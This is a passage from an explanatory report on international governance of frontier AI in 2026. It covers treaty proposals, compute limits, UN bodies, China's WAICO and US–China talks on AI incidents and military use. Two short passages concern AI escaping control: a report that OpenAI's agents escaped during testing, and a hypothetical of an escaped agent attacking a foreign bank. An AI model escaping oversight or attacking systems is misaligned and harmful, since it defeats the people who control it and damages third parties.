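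| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Regulated companies | The United States and its allies at first | Access to chips | A share of the benefits | Loss of chip access |
| Overlapping institutions (Carnegie Endowment) | Whoever national law allows | A different group for each task | Varies | Varies | Varies; many commitments voluntary |

### A cartel of leading states

Several of these plans use control of chips to make other countries comply, which gives the current leaders power over who can catch up. Under the MIRI draft, even members would need the Council's consent to buy chipmaking equipment from one another. Scher and colleagues fear that a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. The consent rule makes sense as a precaution against this, but it would also let the United States or China veto purchases that a new competitor needed.

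Trager and colleagues reply that powerful states may refuse to take part unless they have extra influence. They list several ways to provide it, including votes weighted by GDP, permanent seats and decisions by consensus. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, whichever they are at the time. An AI body could do the same, so that a country gained influence as its AI industry grew. But if export bans kept other countries' industries small, the same governments would keep the seats.

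Countries without frontier developers could have a veto if the board voted in separate groups. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood, gives its environmental, social and economic members equal voting power. Suppose an AI board had 5 frontier states and 35 others. With one vote each, the 35 could impose rules on an industry that only the other 5 had. If every decision needed a majority in both groups, 3 frontier states or 18 others could block it. Neither group could dominate, but the board might be too slow to adjust a compute threshold as training became more efficient.

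### What the other countries would receive

Proposals usually offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that would give up independence without getting a frontier developer in return. The Carnegie Endowment notes that international discussions have focused less on AI's benefits than on its dangers, perhaps because countries of the Global South have been underrepresented in those discussions.

Proposals differ widely in the benefits they offer. Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would inspect companies for governments that could not afford their own regulator, so that poor countries could meet the standard. Inspections alone would not give these countries any AI, but the organisation or another body would also share safe AI technology. This help would lower the cost of joining, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund did.

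Access to a model over the internet would be more useful, and the provider could watch for misuse. But the provider could also cut off access, as happened overnight to Fable 5 customers outside the United States. Chips in the recipient's own country would give it more independence, though most of these plans would have inspectors monitor them. Publishing the weights would give the most independence, but nobody could withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. The benefits that are safest to share therefore leave recipients most dependent on the countries sharing them.

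An agreement could reduce this dependence by guaranteeing each member a minimum amount of computing power and allowing a cutoff only after an independent body finds that the member broke the rules. Many countries would want these terms in the agreement itself because of their experience with nuclear suppliers.

### Abuse by a central authority

The MIRI draft would let its technical body pause training, exempt projects it considered safe and monitor where people with AI research experience worked. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because a private company might build superintelligence that perhaps one to ten people would control.

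That comparison is persuasive only if someone would otherwise soon build a superintelligence that its owners could control. If superintelligence is decades away, the agreement would bring the surveillance long before it prevented any such takeover.

The checks in the draft mostly protect the United States and China from the technical body. The Council could dismiss the body's head, emergency changes to the limits would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them, and inspectors could not remove data from a training site. A smaller member that thought the two governments were abusing their position would have to complain to the Council, which those governments would control. An independent court or a board with other members could give it a fairer hearing.

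### If a major power refuses

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, and that if China halted too, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Their plan therefore requires China to take part from the beginning, and they accept that neither government is willing yet. In the meantime they suggest smaller steps, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

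The plans based on trade could start without China. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could agree on standards and use access to their markets to draw others in. This should work well on a small country that depends on imported chips, but less well on China, which has a large home market and a growing chip industry. An American refusal to join would be even more damaging, since Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips and a coalition without the United States could not easily withhold them.

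Trager and colleagues also point out that the great powers had similar interests in aviation and in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries, but that their interests diverge more on AI. A country might use a monitoring body to learn a rival's secrets.

### End dates and limits that bind the leaders first

The MIRI draft has no end date. Its members would meet every three years to review it, but only the Council could change it. With a sunset clause, the agreement would lapse unless members renewed it, so smaller countries could demand a better deal at each renewal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members gave up that leverage in 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely.

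With a known expiry date, every government would also know when to have its chips and training plans ready. In Gan's model, cooperation becomes harder to sustain as chips accumulate during a pause. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by letting the Council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. The Council's special powers could instead expire while the compute limits stay in force. Smaller members could then renegotiate who governs the halt without restarting the race.

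A compute limit restricts the leaders' next models first, since a country with no frontier developer has no large training runs to cancel. But that country gives up the chance to catch up, while the leaders keep the models they have. The leaders could balance this by accepting inspection before anyone else. Scher and colleagues describe a staged version in which governments would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 over the next 30. The countries with the most computing power would have the most to disclose at the start, whereas under Baruch's plan the weaker side would have disclosed first. However, owners of smaller data centres would have more time to hide their chips.

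## What international cooperation exists at the end of 2026

No government has adopted any of these draft treaties, but countries have created several international bodies and agreements on AI, so some framework exists. It matters more whether any of these arrangements could restrain frontier AI in countries that distrust each other. Five questions help to answer that. Is the arrangement legally binding? Does it include both the United States and China? Does it cover the development of frontier models as well as their use? Can anyone check compliance? Does breaking the rules have consequences?

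| Arrangement | Binding? | Both the US and China? | Frontier development? | Checks on compliance? | Consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for countries that ratify it | No, China is outside | Mostly not | Members report on themselves | None of its own |
| G7 Hiroshima process | No | No, China is outside | Yes | Companies report on themselves | No |
| AI summits | No | Both attend, but don't always sign | In some declarations | No | No |
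| Network of safety institutes | No | No, China is outside | Tests models | No | No |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No | Both are UN members | Studied and discussed | No | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Yes, its founding agreement | No, the US is outside | No known limits | None known | None known |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | Yes | Discussed | No | No |

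Some arrangements are legally binding, but only non-binding ones are open to both of the two leading AI powers. No arrangement of either kind limits how capable a model may become.

### Agreements made before 2026

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States signed it under President Biden, but signing alone does not make a country a party. The convention largely leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, and parties can exempt activities that protect their national security. A government could therefore comply with it while racing to train a more capable model.

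In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, used its Hiroshima process to produce a voluntary code for companies building the most advanced AI systems. Companies that follow it test their systems for risks, report incidents and publish their models' limitations. Since 2025 companies have been able to describe how they follow the code in a common questionnaire, but nobody checks their answers.

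At the first AI summit, hosted by Britain in November 2023, the United States and China signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement but the United States and Britain refused. Government testing bodies from the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and several other places formed a network in 2024 to compare methods and test models together. They have expertise that an inspection body would need, but they can test only the models that developers and governments let them see, as Britain's AI Security Institute found in September 2026.

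Some researchers think governments should keep this scattered arrangement, which resembles the overlapping institutions the Carnegie Endowment proposed. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) compares the arrangement to the internet, which works without a central governing body. If one group fails at a task, another may succeed.

This is a good argument for spreading out research and standards-writing. It is a weaker argument for restraint, because two rivals have to accept the same limit at the same time, and a second forum doesn't help if they have refused in the first. Kerry and colleagues themselves expected the deepest cooperation to be among allies, and thought limits on military AI would have to start with the United States and China because no broader consensus was possible without them.

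### What the United Nations does

The United Nations has two new AI bodies: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments. The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next is due in May 2027. According to Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, the panel published a preliminary report at the Geneva meeting that stressed the urgent need for guardrails. Secretary-General António Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network to help countries build their own AI skills.

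The panel reviews evidence and can influence governments by warning them, but it has no power to enter a data centre or order a company to stop. When OpenAI's agents escaped during testing in July, the panel called the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

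The UN also works on technical standards, though less prominently. In July the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a group on how to identify people and AI agents online, with the backing of 54 governments. At a June meeting of the agency's security standards group, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from World Bank client countries. Developing countries therefore have a voice there that they lack in the G7. The agency can set standards for authenticating or suspending an AI agent, but only governments can make them mandatory.

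### China's new organisation

China has also created its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. By late November the agreement had 38 signatories, according to the Russian business site Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). China was the first to ratify the agreement.

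WAICO is meant to spread AI more widely. Its members plan to exchange experience and technology, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that the founding agreement sets no conditions on members' political systems and strongly emphasizes narrowing the technology gap between rich and poor countries. At the first summit, in Beijing in November, Iran's delegates asked for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries.

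Safety is among WAICO's stated aims, so members could later give it a role in testing models. But none of its reported tasks involves inspecting developers or limiting training, and most companies that such limits would affect are American. Before the November APEC summit in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States, which is not a member, to join. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, relaying the South China Morning Post, describes WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI and chip supply chains from China.

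### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments deal with each other more directly in bilateral talks. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Officials held the first session in September as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry. Trump and Xi then endorsed the dialogue during Xi's state visit to Washington, and met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments have described the results differently.

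| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| State visit, announced 25–26 September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI | The two countries should coordinate on AI to prevent safety risks and keep it under human control |

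The September accounts differ only in the name of the technology, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". The Chinese account is *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a short dispatch by the state news agency Xinhua. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

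Even a vaguely defined channel for reporting AI incidents could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese bank, the US government could explain, before China decided how to retaliate, that nobody had ordered the attack. But the channel depends on governments reporting their own failures. A country secretly preparing a breakout would not announce it, so the channel adds little to verification.

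The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the September talks, mentioned joint procedures as a possible next step. These would deal with AI agents that nobody can control and with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government. Such dangers would hurt both countries, and the superpowers cooperated against a similar one when they limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

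On 10 November, a week before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said in a speech in New York that the United States expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Sharing test methods is one of the easier forms of cooperation because each side can see what it has received. It is still risky, because a good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information.

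In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate more closely so that AI always remains under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), which cites Xinhua. Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Rediff, 2026). VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

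The Chinese wording is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it, because it concerns AI in general and doesn't mention military decisions. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the governments have not explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. They would have to define a major military action and decide whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is really involved. In November 2024, Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House did put that one in writing.

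The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on AI development. They have not announced a cap on compute, a pause in training or a delay in releasing any model. It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place as a separate meeting. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington tightened its technology controls days before the summit and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

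### American opposition to global rules

The American government opposes international authority over AI much more firmly than it opposes talking to China. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", though he said people had to watch the technology carefully. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, welcomed diplomacy in September but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

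Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there, according to the Russian technology site CNews (*Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026). As in 1946, a government that expects to keep its lead has little reason to accept common limits.

This position could change under a new government, or sooner. In late November the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, about the danger of losing control of AI. Her demand goes far beyond anything the two presidents have discussed, though one member of Congress cannot set foreign policy.

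### What China wants

China presents itself as the defender of international rules, and its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation on safety. He said the opposing position served some major powers' attempt to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony". His accusation applies the concentration claim to countries, and American chip controls are an obvious target.

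CNews reports that the Chinese side also called for restrictions on AI for the sake of security, though such a general call doesn't commit China to stopping at a particular point. The clearest Chinese rejection of a slowdown came from the state-run *Global Times*, which dismissed Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier as an attempt to hold China back. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale* reports that when Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he criticised limits on exports of advanced chips and described AI development as a "symphony" of international cooperation.

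China also has a strategic reason to be wary of a joint pause, which would preserve the American lead. Beijing might accept a joint limit if it also received better access to chips, but in November Washington was moving to reduce that access.

### Developing countries and access

Many developing countries worry less about a race between the powers than about being left out. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement that led to the scientific panel. She told Goldberg, host of the podcast Global Dispatches, that some countries suspected talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology and feared another arrangement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dwan also sees newer and growing agreement that governments need to discuss safety, so she does not think the suspicion has blocked all progress.

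On 24 November a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 57 for a Russian draft resolution that appealed to these concerns and was co-authored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and companies, asks for wider access for developing countries, and leaves out military uses. Brazil, India and China voted in favour, while the United States and the European Union objected. Russian sources report 42 abstentions, but EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, reports 47.

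Russia's deputy ambassador said that Western countries had resisted the passages on sharing technology and helping poorer countries. That is one side's account, and some governments may have objected mainly to the sponsors or to giving the United Nations a larger role. The full Assembly will vote in December, but its resolutions do not bind members, so even a large majority could not oblige any country to share models or chips.

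Guterres made the same complaint at the Shanghai conference in July, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A deal between only the United States and China might be quicker to reach than one among 193 countries, but it would not address this complaint.

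### The setback on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty restricts especially inhumane weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block a new agreement. In November 2026 they postponed discussion of regulating AI weapons until 2028, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Russia's UN ambassador had said his country saw no reason for further limits on military AI.

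Twelve years of talks on just one use of AI, in weapons, have not produced a binding treaty. That is a discouraging precedent for a quick agreement on frontier models, which have many more uses and far greater commercial value. But the comparison is imperfect, because states might accept common safety tests for civilian models while refusing limits on weapons.

### Plans for 2027

On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by next year, with independent and credible oversight. The Brussels Times reports that he also called for action against autonomous weapons. He is about to leave office, so his successor would have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

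Smaller powers have made more detailed proposals. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which 22 leaders signed, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore. The signatories want compulsory testing before deployment, and they asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when models cross agreed levels of capability. Five days later Singapore proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. It would begin with comparable testing methods and shared reports of incidents across borders, and its model for verification is the IAEA. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration supporting the idea.

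An institution of this kind could satisfy four of the five questions if governments gave it legal powers, inspectors and penalties. It would still lack the United States and China, the countries that matter most, because neither signed the September call. But the signatories could require tests for models sold in their own markets. Biometric Update warns that broad pre-release requirements could delay legitimate security research and burden smaller developers. The legislators worry that countries without major AI companies have no say over models they increasingly depend on.

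The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December to build political support before the Global Dialogue in May. The Assembly would probably have to pass a resolution opening negotiations before it could begin work on a convention like Singapore's. The 58 legislators have asked it to pass such a resolution.
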